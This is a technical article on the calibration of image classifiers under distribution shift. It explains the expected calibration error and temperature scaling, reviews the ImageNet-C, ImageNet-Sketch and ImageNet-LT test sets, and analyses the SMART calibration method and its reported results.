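# Calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift: testing on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-LT

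## What calibration means and why a shift can break it

For each image, a classifier outputs a predicted class and a probability that this class is right, called its confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Calibration matters when people use the confidence to make decisions. For example, a hospital might accept a classifier's high-confidence readings of scans and send the rest to a physician, but this fails if many of the high-confidence readings are wrong.

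Researchers usually measure calibration on test images from the same source as the training images. In use, the images change, for example when a lens blurs, a drawing replaces a photograph, or a rare class becomes common. Any such change is called a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, but a classifier could still be calibrated if its confidence fell by the same amount. Researchers can test whether it does with three variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C varies image quality, with artificial corruptions such as blur and pixelation at five levels of severity. ImageNet-Sketch varies style, with drawings of the ImageNet classes instead of photographs. ImageNet-LT varies class frequency, with many training images for some classes and very few for others.

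### Logits, softmax and confidence

A neural network for $K$ classes computes $K$ scores for each image, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.84. Raw confidence is the trained network's confidence before any adjustment.

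Nothing in the softmax formula makes 0.84 a frequency. The hope that it might be one comes from training. Networks typically learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. With unlimited data this loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. Real networks have limited data and can overfit, so the match needs checking. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition to check as

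$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence lies above its accuracy and underconfident where it lies below.

This condition concerns only the top class. Stricter versions include class-wise calibration, which requires the probability for each class to match that class's frequency, and canonical calibration, which requires the whole list of $K$ probabilities to match the class frequencies jointly. Most tests on ImageNet use the top-class version, which is the weakest of the three and the easiest to estimate.

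Even a canonically calibrated classifier can be a poor one. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the extreme case of a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs the overall class frequencies, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless. On a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, its confidence and accuracy would both be 0.001. A calibration figure therefore means little without the classifier's accuracy.

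### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

A test set holds very few images at any exact confidence, so the usual method is to group images of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, treat the diagram as an estimate of the true calibration map, the function that gives the classifier's true accuracy at each confidence it can output. This map depends on the images as well as on the network, so a shift in the images can change it.

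The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ images in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of images in a bin, $\text{acc}$ their accuracy and $\text{conf}$ their mean confidence. Take 1,000 test images that fall into three bins:

| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of images | Contribution (points) |
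|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The ECE is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 4.7 percentage points. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so the 100 underconfident images add to the total just as the 900 overconfident ones do. Over the whole set, mean confidence is 0.820 and accuracy is 0.783, a difference of only 3.7 points, because the underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence. You can't tell from the ECE alone whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, and under shift the direction matters a good deal. The ECE also depends on the number and placement of the bins, and the binned estimate is biased.

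### Temperature scaling

A post-hoc calibrator is a rule that changes the confidence after training while the network itself stays fixed. The most popular one, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence, while one below 1 does the opposite. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other rule linear in the logits always preserves the predicted class, so a more flexible calibrator must either be nonlinear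 or risk changing some predictions.

To fit $T$, one runs the network on labelled images held out from training and picks the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood on them. With the logits above, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ raises the loss on an image by 0.29 if the first class is the true one and lowers it by 0.71 if the second is. The higher temperature therefore gives a lower average loss once the network gets more than about 29% of such images wrong, although its confidence of 0.84 implied an error rate of only 16%. In general, the fitted temperature is higher when the network is overconfident and lower when it is underconfident.

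The search for $T$ is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has exactly one minimum, provided the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. If it misclassifies none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. This can happen by chance when the calibration set is too small, and scaling then makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro also trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether a set of two-class probabilities was calibrated.

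Temperature scaling became popular because Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the day were overconfident and that fitting a single number, the temperature, fixed most of the problem. They split ImageNet's validation images into 25,000 for fitting and 25,000 for testing. ECE fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 for a 161-layer DenseNet and from 5.5 to 1.9 for a 152-layer ResNet (both are convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time). Their explanation for the overconfidence was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

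The 2017 finding of overconfidence is a poor guide to newer models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found several later families both more accurate and better calibrated than those of 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three even newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. The 2017 method is still used, along with an assumption that Guo and colleagues state openly, that the images used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution.

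### Covariate shift and label shift

Let $P$ be the distribution on which the classifier was trained or its calibrator fitted, and $Q$ the distribution on which it is used. We can say little about what happens to confidence without some restriction on how $P$ and $Q$ differ, and two such restrictions are standard.

Under covariate shift, the images change but the relation of image to label does not:

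$$P(X) \neq Q(X), \qquad P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X).$$

Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the images within each class look as they did before:

$$P(Y) \neq Q(Y), \qquad P(X \mid Y) = Q(X \mid Y).$$

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used during a January outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but a symptom such as a cough, which is weak evidence of the disease in August, is much stronger evidence in January.

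Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, class the corruptions of ImageNet-C as covariate shift, and sketches fit that description too. The label is partly a convention, because a heavily blurred photograph may resemble nothing in the clean data, and then no one can check whether $P(Y \mid X)$ has stayed the same for it.

A change in class frequencies is easier to mistake for covariate shift, because it also changes the overall mix of images. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, objects to an earlier paper that described a move from balanced training data to long-tailed test data as covariate shift. He argues that label shift is the better description because only the class frequencies have changed. He seems right, and the distinction matters in practice because a correction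 for covariate shift assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed, which is not true when class frequencies change.

### Why the relation does not carry over

Fitting a calibrator means learning how confidence relates to accuracy on one set of images. Corruption lowers accuracy, but confidence depends only on the differences between logits, and the model was not trained to match those differences to accuracy on corrupted images. Suppose noise changes the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 4 and 1. The prediction is now the second class, which is wrong if the first was right, but the confidence is still 0.84. A fixed temperature does not help, because it gives both sets of logits the same confidence.

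The effect is weaker on real images but similar. Ovadia and colleagues tested a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet images under 16 types of corruption at five strengths, and both accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption got stronger. After temperature scaling on clean images, ECE was low under weak corruption but much higher under strong corruption. They conclude that good calibration on ordinary validation images does not guarantee good calibration on shifted ones.

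A shift can also lower the ECE. Hekler and colleagues report that shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so its effect on the ECE depends on whether a network is overconfident or underconfident on clean images. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.85 and a mean confidence of 0.75 on clean images. If blur reduces these to 0.70 and 0.68, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 because confidence fell less than accuracy. Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in the underconfident newer models, whose ECE fell as corruption grew. A low ECE on shifted images can therefore come from two errors that offset each other, underconfidence on clean images and too small a drop in confidence under shift.

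Covariate shift does not always harm calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition under which the relation between confidence and accuracy carries over. At each confidence level, the images that receive that confidence must have the same average true probability of being classified correctly under $P$ and $Q$. In their example, the input is a single number $x$, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on +0.5 in the target data. The classifier gives one class a probability of 0.75 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, and the true probability is 0.5 at both points. The shift moves probability from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, but the classifier remains 25 points overconfident at that confidence level. This works because the example is symmetric. There is no such reason to expect corrupted photographs given a confidence of 0.84 to be as easy to classify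 as clean ones given the same confidence. Even where the condition holds, the overall ECE can change, because a shift may move images from bins with small gaps between confidence and accuracy into bins with large ones.

Label shift miscalibrates even an ideal classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct one that outputs the exact class probabilities for two equally common classes, then change the class frequencies to 20% and 80%. By Bayes' rule, the new correct probabilities are found by multiplying each old one by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old frequency (here 0.4 and 1.6), then rescaling the two so that they sum to one. An image that the classifier rates at 50–50 now has an 80% chance of belonging to the common class. At a confidence of 0.80, the classifier is right 94% of the time when it predicts the common class but only 50% of the time when it predicts the rare one.

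This would not show up in the ECE at all. In the bin at 0.80, the underconfident and overconfident predictions average out to an accuracy of exactly 80%, because the two classes in the example mirror each other. Real classes are rarely so evenly matched. Suppose that, among images given a confidence of 0.80, a network is right on 90% of those from one class and 60% of those from another. An equal mix of the two classes in that bin has an accuracy of 75%, and a nine-to-one mix favoring the first class has 87%. The same network then looks overconfident on one test set and underconfident on the other, even though no image has changed in appearance.

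## Preparing the three test sets

All three test sets use ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a network trained on ImageNet needs no changes to classify their images. Two of them reuse ImageNet's validation photographs, the 50,000 images on which Guo and colleagues fitted and tested their temperatures.

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of test images | ImageNet validation photographs, corrupted in 75 ways | Google image search | ImageNet validation photographs, unchanged |
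| Number of test images | 3.75 million | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Test images per class | 3,750 | 50 | 50 |
| Own training images | none | none | 115,800 |

### ImageNet-C: corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to every validation photograph at five severities. The types fall into four families, and each family has one extra type outside the main set:

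| Family | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

The corruption algorithms imitate effects that occur in real cameras and files. For example, zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and pixelation occurs when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruption within each severity level where they could, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has slight JPEG damage in addition to its named corruption. At severity 1, this damage could be a noticeable part of the total change, so a careful tester would save the clean comparison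 images the same way.

Papers report results on 15, 16 or 19 of ImageNet-C's corruption types. The main set has 15 types, and the set of 19 adds four extras. Hendrycks and Dietterich provided the extras for tuning, because researchers who tune a method on the main types will overestimate how well it handles new ones. So an average over all 19 is fair only if nobody tuned on the extras.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, count 16 corruption types, including saturation, which is one of the extras. This count matches neither set. They leave out brightness, contrast and saturation because their network's training had already varied all three, and pixelation because they used it for calibration. That would leave 12 types in the test.

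Averages over different lists of corruptions are not comparable, because some corruptions are much harder than others. If a network's ECE averages 8 points over the 15 main types and 4 points over the extras, its average over all 19 is 7.2, but only because the list is longer. For accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Salvador and colleagues average the ECE without such an adjustment, so the corruptions with the largest errors contribute most to the average.

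### What an average over severities hides

Many summaries also average over the five severities, which can hide large differences between them. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) tested prediction sets on ImageNet-C. A prediction set is a list of classes that should include the true class a chosen share of the time, here 90%. They used clean images to set the rule for making these lists. The lists then included the true class for 79% of images at severity 1, 59% at severity 3 and 30% at severity 5. The mean of these three figures is 56%, which is close to the result at severity 3 but far from the other two.

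The average list grew only from 2.7 classes at severity 1 to 3.3 at severity 5. Reaching 90% coverage at severity 5 would have taken lists of about 339 of the 1,000 classes, so on many of these images the network could barely tell the classes apart. Prediction-set coverage and ECE are different measures, but both depend on the network's probabilities.

Averaging ECE over the five severities can mislead. A network with an ECE of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 points at severities 1 to 5 averages 8 points, and so does a network with an ECE of 8 at every severity. The first is better on slightly blurred images and much worse on badly blurred ones. Reporting only severity 5 can also mislead, because the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested had their largest calibration errors under mild corruption. It is safest to report every severity separately.

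An average over ImageNet-C gives all corruption types and severities equal weight, regardless of how often they occur in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency, but no one knows those frequencies in general, and they differ from camera to camera. The ImageNet-C average is useful for comparing networks, but it does not predict a network's ECE on images from a particular camera.

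The list of corruptions also omits occlusions, translations and rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes, although the extra corruption type spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, comes close to an occlusion. Each image has only one named corruption, whereas a photograph taken from a moving car at night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Results on ImageNet-C therefore support claims only about single, familiar kinds of damage to a photograph.

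### Keeping the source photographs apart

Fitting a temperature on the clean validation images and then testing on all of ImageNet-C uses the same photographs twice. Corruption changes the logits, but a photograph that is easy to classify when clean probably stays easier than average under mild blur. The calibrator may therefore do better than it would on corrupted versions of new photographs. The advantage is probably tiny for temperature scaling, because a single number fitted on thousands of images cannot store the details of each one. A more flexible calibrator could benefit more from the overlap.

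Avoiding the problem costs little. Salvador and colleagues kept 5,000 validation photographs for calibration and tested only on corrupted versions of the other 45,000.

ImageNet-C has to be split into fitting and test data by photograph, not by file. Suppose a researcher who wants to fit on corrupted images pools all 75 versions of every photograph and randomly picks 10% of the files for fitting. The chance that none of a test image's 74 other versions is in the fitting data is $0.9^{74}$, or about 0.04%, so nearly every photograph in the test data would also be in the fitting data. The 3.75 million files also provide much less information than 3.75 million separate photographs would, because they are versions of only 50,000 photographs.

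### ImageNet-Sketch: drawings from the web

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings designed to match ImageNet's validation set in classes and size. The largest earlier sketch collection they mention had 345 classes. For each ImageNet class, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and collected 100 images. They then manually deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes. The final set has 50 images per class.

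None of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings is a version of a validation photograph, so a calibrator can use the whole validation set without the overlap that affects ImageNet-C. The classes are also equally common in the drawings and the validation set, so a change in ECE between the two cannot come from a change in class frequencies.

After the cleaning, some classes had fewer than 50 images left, so Wang and colleagues filled them up with flipped and rotated copies. These near-duplicates give some drawings extra weight, because a confident mistake on a drawing will often recur on its mirror image. They matter more to anyone who splits the sketches into fitting and test sets. A drawing and its copy can end up in different sets, so it is worth searching for the copies first.

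Some of the labels are debatable. AlexNet classified one sketch as a goblet with a confidence of 0.74, but the label was "red wine". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the image does show part of a goblet, yet the prediction still counts as a confident mistake. Faulty labels make a classifier look more overconfident than it is. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the classifier never agrees with a wrong label. If it is truly right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.90, its measured accuracy on them will be 85.5%, and it will seem overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

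A drawing differs from a photograph in colour, texture and background, so a poor result on ImageNet-Sketch cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. The result also applies only to black-and-white sketches that the people cleaning the set could recognise, and not to paintings or colour cartoons, which are different shifts.

### Run-to-run variation on sketches

Accuracy varies more from one training run to another on ImageNet-Sketch than on ordinary ImageNet images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training images. Their accuracy on the ImageNet validation set averaged 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points.

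Most of that variation is luck with borderline images. Each network gets a slightly different selection of them right, and with a finite test set these differences do not fully cancel out. To find out how much the networks really differ, Jordan subtracts the part of the variance that luck would produce:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(\text{err}_i)\right)$$

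Here $n$ is the number of test images, $\text{err}_S$ is a network's error rate on the whole test set, and $\text{err}_i$ is 1 if the network gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Each variance is across the 1,000 networks. The sum is the variance the error rate would have if mistakes on different images were independent. The variance left after subtracting this sum estimates how much the networks' error rates would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images.

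By this estimate, the standard deviation is 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points for sketches, more than seven times as much. Jordan found the same pattern on two other shifted test sets, with standard deviations of about 0.18 points, and does not know why.

The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run, or 0.36 points. If a study trains each of two architectures once, a difference of up to about 0.7 points in their accuracy on sketches could easily come from the seeds. Jordan did not measure ECE, but it depends on accuracy, so it probably varies between runs too. A researcher cannot use ordinary accuracy to pick a typical run, because it explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on sketches. Small differences in ECE on ImageNet-Sketch are therefore weak evidence that two architectures differ in calibration,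 unless the study trained each one several times.

### ImageNet-LT: unequal classes

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-LT in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* by changing ImageNet's training data while keeping the test images the same. They sampled the training images so that class sizes follow a power law (a Pareto distribution with a power value of 6). A few classes (the head) have many images, and the rest (the long tail) have few. The sample has 115,800 images, with 1,280 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Liu and colleagues report accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20.

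The ImageNet-LT test set is ImageNet's original validation set. It has 50 images per class, so head and tail classes have the same influence on accuracy (*Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels*, 2023).

For a network trained on the long-tailed sample, this test is a severe label shift. The largest class makes up 1.1% of the training images and the smallest 0.004%, but each makes up 0.1% of the test images. Correcting for the new frequencies by Bayes' rule would mean multiplying the largest class's probability by 0.09 and the smallest's by 23, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1.

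For validation, Liu and colleagues took 20 images per class from ImageNet's original training set. These images are suitable for fitting a calibrator if the network was trained from scratch on the long-tailed sample, as theirs was. A network first trained on all of ImageNet has already learned from them, so its accuracy on them will be unusually high and a temperature fitted on them will probably be too low. The ImageNet validation photographs cannot be used instead, because they are the test set.

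The tail in ImageNet-LT is artificial. Liu and colleagues took the class order from an earlier benchmark, which had randomly divided the classes into 389 base classes and 611 novel ones, and they made the 389 base classes the largest. The tail classes are rare only in the dataset, and there is no reason to expect them to be harder to recognise than the head classes. Rare species or diseases may well be harder to recognise, for example because they resemble common ones.

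The ImageNet-LT training set is about 9% of the size of ImageNet's. A network trained on it has less data as well as unequal classes, and either could affect its calibration. Training a second network on a balanced sample of the same size, with about 116 images per class, would separate the two effects.

### Overlap with web-scale training data

The three sets date from 2019, and their makers designed them for networks trained on ImageNet. Many newer models first train on hundreds of millions of web images, including many blurred photographs and drawings. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution (outside what the training data cover) for such models.

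The LAION-C paper compares ImageNet-C with LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. A search of LAION for the names of the corruptions easily found images that resemble those in ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the paper's new benchmark, LAION-C. The accuracy of recent models has levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varies widely on LAION-C.

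This shows convincingly that web data include such corruptions. It is weaker evidence that exposure to them explains the high accuracy of web-trained models, since a model that generalises well would also score highly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes a more direct test using CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions and does very well on shifted versions of ImageNet. The researchers removed the training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do, then trained new models on the rest. The new models did not perform significantly worse, and they still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained models of matching performance. Close matches between training and test images therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's generalisation. But the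 remaining training images may still include many drawings and blurred photographs, so the result does not show that sketches or blur were new to the models.

Neither study measured calibration, but both affect how to interpret a calibration result. A low ECE on ImageNet-C is good evidence that a web-trained model is well calibrated on blurred and noisy photographs, but much weaker evidence about corruptions absent from its training data. The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch came from the web, so a later crawl could also have added the same files to the model's training data. A class with five images in ImageNet-LT may have had thousands during web-scale training, in which case it is not really a tail class for that model. A calibration result on any of the three sets should therefore include a description of the model's earlier training data.

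Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. It has six artificial distortions, each at five levels. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They applied these to 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 images. Across nine models trained on LAION images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other shifted test sets, so LAION-C separates the models better.

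LAION-C needs some adaptation before it can serve as a calibration test. Its photographs come from the ImageNet validation set, so it requires the same precautions as ImageNet-C. At the top level of damage, either people or a standard vision transformer (a newer design than the convolutional network) did no better than chance, so accuracy there is a poor guide to accuracy under moderate damage.

To choose among the 16 broad classes, Li and colleagues average a network's probabilities over the ImageNet classes that make up each one. This is a reasonable way to choose a class, but the average is not a confidence, since it can never exceed 0.05 for a broad class made up of 20 ImageNet classes. To compute an ECE, one would instead add up the probabilities within each broad class and rescale the 16 totals so that they sum to one. The result would still not be comparable with an ECE over 1,000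 classes, because confusing two breeds of dog would no longer count as a mistake.

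## Deciding what data the calibrator is fitted on

The choice of images to fit the calibrator on can matter more than the choice of calibrator. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 50-layer ResNet classifies 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only 24.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Suppose a crude calibrator gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to the network's accuracy on the fitting images. If it is fitted on photographs, every drawing gets a confidence of 0.76, and the ECE on drawings is 52 points. If it is fitted on 10,000 labelled drawings, the other 40,000 get a confidence of about 0.24, and the ECE on them is around 0.4 points, all of it from sampling error.

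That second figure is lower than any Guo, Tao and colleagues report for ImageNet-Sketch, even though the calibrator is useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. A low ECE on shifted images therefore means little unless we know where the images used to fit the calibrator came from.

### Four kinds of fitting data

| Fitting images | What a low ECE on the shifted test set then supports |
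|---|---|
| Clean labelled images | A calibrator fitted before use still works after this shift, with no information about it |
| Clean images plus simulated shifts or unrelated images | The calibrator copes with shifts other than those used to fit it |
| Unlabelled target images | Someone who can collect images in the new setting, but not label them, can restore calibration there |
| Labelled target images | Someone who can label images in the new setting can match confidence to accuracy there |

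Fitting the calibrator on clean images alone is the hardest test and the closest to an unexpected change, such as a lens that fogs up after the camera is in use. A low ECE on sketches would be impressive for a calibrator fitted this way, because its fitting data included no sketches.

When the calibrator is fitted on simulated shifts, the strength of the claim depends on how much those shifts differ from the test shifts. The minimum is to leave the corruption used for fitting out of the test, as Salvador and colleagues did with pixelation. Gaussian blur and defocus blur are very similar, so a good result on defocus blur is weak evidence that a calibrator fitted on Gaussian blur will work on snow.

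Methods that fit the calibrator on unlabelled target images rely on an assumption in place of the missing labels. The most common approach, as Dong and colleagues explain, weights each labelled clean image by how much more common such images are in the target data than in the clean data. This becomes unstable when the weights are very large. Anyone reporting such a method should state whether the unlabelled images used for fitting were the test images. Fitting on the test images is legitimate if the user will have the whole batch before needing any confidences, but not if images arrive one at a time.

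When the calibrator is fitted on labelled target images, its fitting and test images come from the same distribution. The only shift is between the network's training data and the calibrator's fitting data. The test therefore shows whether a calibrator of that form can describe the network's errors on sketches, which is useful if some sketches can be labelled, but it gives no evidence that the calibrator is robust to shift.

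On ImageNet-C, one can also fit either a single calibrator for all corruptions or a separate one for each. Separate calibrators usually give a lower ECE, but using them requires knowing which corruption each new image has.

### How SMART chooses a temperature

SMART, from Guo, Tao and colleagues, is a good example because its results on shifted images are unusually strong, but it is unclear what data it was fitted on. Ordinary temperature scaling divides every image's logits by the same number, the temperature. SMART picks a temperature for each image from its margin $m$, the largest logit minus the second largest. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 have a margin of 2.

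A tiny neural network turns the margin into a temperature:

$$T(m) = \text{softplus}\bigl(W_2 \, \text{ReLU}(W_1 m + b_1) + b_2\bigr) + 0.1$$

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Each of the 16 hidden units has one incoming weight, one bias and one outgoing weight, and the output has its own bias, so the network has 49 parameters. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, is always positive, which keeps $T(m)$ positive, so dividing the logits by it cannot change the predicted class. This is consistent with Mattei and Loureiro's proof, since a temperature that depends on the logits makes the rule nonlinear.

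The theoretical case for the margin is that it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. To reach a confidence $\hat{p}$ above one half with $K$ classes, the temperature must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{\log\bigl((K-1)/S\bigr)} \le T \le \frac{m}{\log(1/S)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

With two classes, the limits on the temperature are equal, so the margin determines it exactly. With 1,000 classes, a margin of 4 and a target of 0.80, the temperature can be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.9, a sixfold range. This interval widens as the margin grows, because both limits are proportional to the margin, although Guo, Tao and colleagues write that it narrows. Their experiments support using the margin better than their theory does. On clean ImageNet, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.52 points when the small network received the margin, 0.87 when it received all the logits and 0.97 when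 it received the confidence.

SMART also changes what the fitting tries to minimise. Temperature scaling normally minimises the negative log-likelihood, and SMART minimises a smoothed version of the ECE. The ordinary ECE is hard to optimise because an image's contribution jumps when its confidence crosses the edge of a bin. SMART instead spreads each image over 15 bins, with the largest weights on the bins nearest its confidence, and minimises

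$$\sum_{b=1}^{15} \pi_b \left( \sqrt{(\hat{p}_b - \hat{a}_b)^2 + \delta^2} - \delta \right), \qquad \delta = 0.001.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, and $\hat{p}_b$ and $\hat{a}_b$ are their weighted mean confidence and accuracy. The square root behaves like an absolute value but has no sharp corner at zero.

Much of the improvement depends on this objective. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, temperature scaling had an ECE of 3.73 points on clean ImageNet, and SMART fitted with the negative log-likelihood had 3.62. With the smoothed ECE, SMART reached 0.48 and temperature scaling 3.08, so the gain came from combining the margin with the smoothed ECE. This comparison favours SMART, because it minimises nearly the same quantity that is used to score it.

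SMART does not detect shift. If noise swaps the top two logits, the margin and the confidence stay the same, just as with a fixed temperature. On clean ImageNet, the fitted temperature rose almost linearly with the margin for the ResNet-50 but followed a U shape for ViT-B/16. Guo, Tao and colleagues conclude that the relation between margin and temperature depends on the architecture and the dataset, so there is no reason to expect a curve fitted on photographs to suit sketches.

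### The results on corrupted photographs and sketches

The table gives the paper's results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Sketch and, for comparison, clean ImageNet. The ImageNet-C results are averages over all corruption types at severity 5. All ECE figures are in points and are means over five runs. DenseNet-121 and the ResNet are convolutional networks, and the other three models are transformers. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy, so it is much more flexible than a single temperature.

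| Test set | Network | Accuracy (%) | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | Spline | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| | Swin-B | 83.2 | 5.05 | 3.91 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 76.0 | 6.39 | 3.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 19.2 | 13.82 | 1.97 | 5.61 | 0.62 |
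| | DenseNet-121 | 21.3 | 12.57 | 1.58 | 5.18 | 0.63 |
| | Swin-B | 40.8 | 12.03 | 5.82 | 2.58 | 1.23 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 41.1 | 8.28 | 5.24 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| | ViT-B/32 | 37.8 | 7.69 | 5.10 | 1.43 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 22.32 | 2.06 | 9.76 | 0.92 |
| | DenseNet-121 | 24.3 | 20.13 | 1.67 | 9.20 | 0.59 |
| | Swin-B | 31.5 | 24.61 | 6.50 | 8.66 | 1.26 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 29.4 | 16.57 | 5.75 | 5.70 | 0.98 |
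| | ViT-B/32 | 27.8 | 14.22 | 4.99 | 4.07 | 0.87 |

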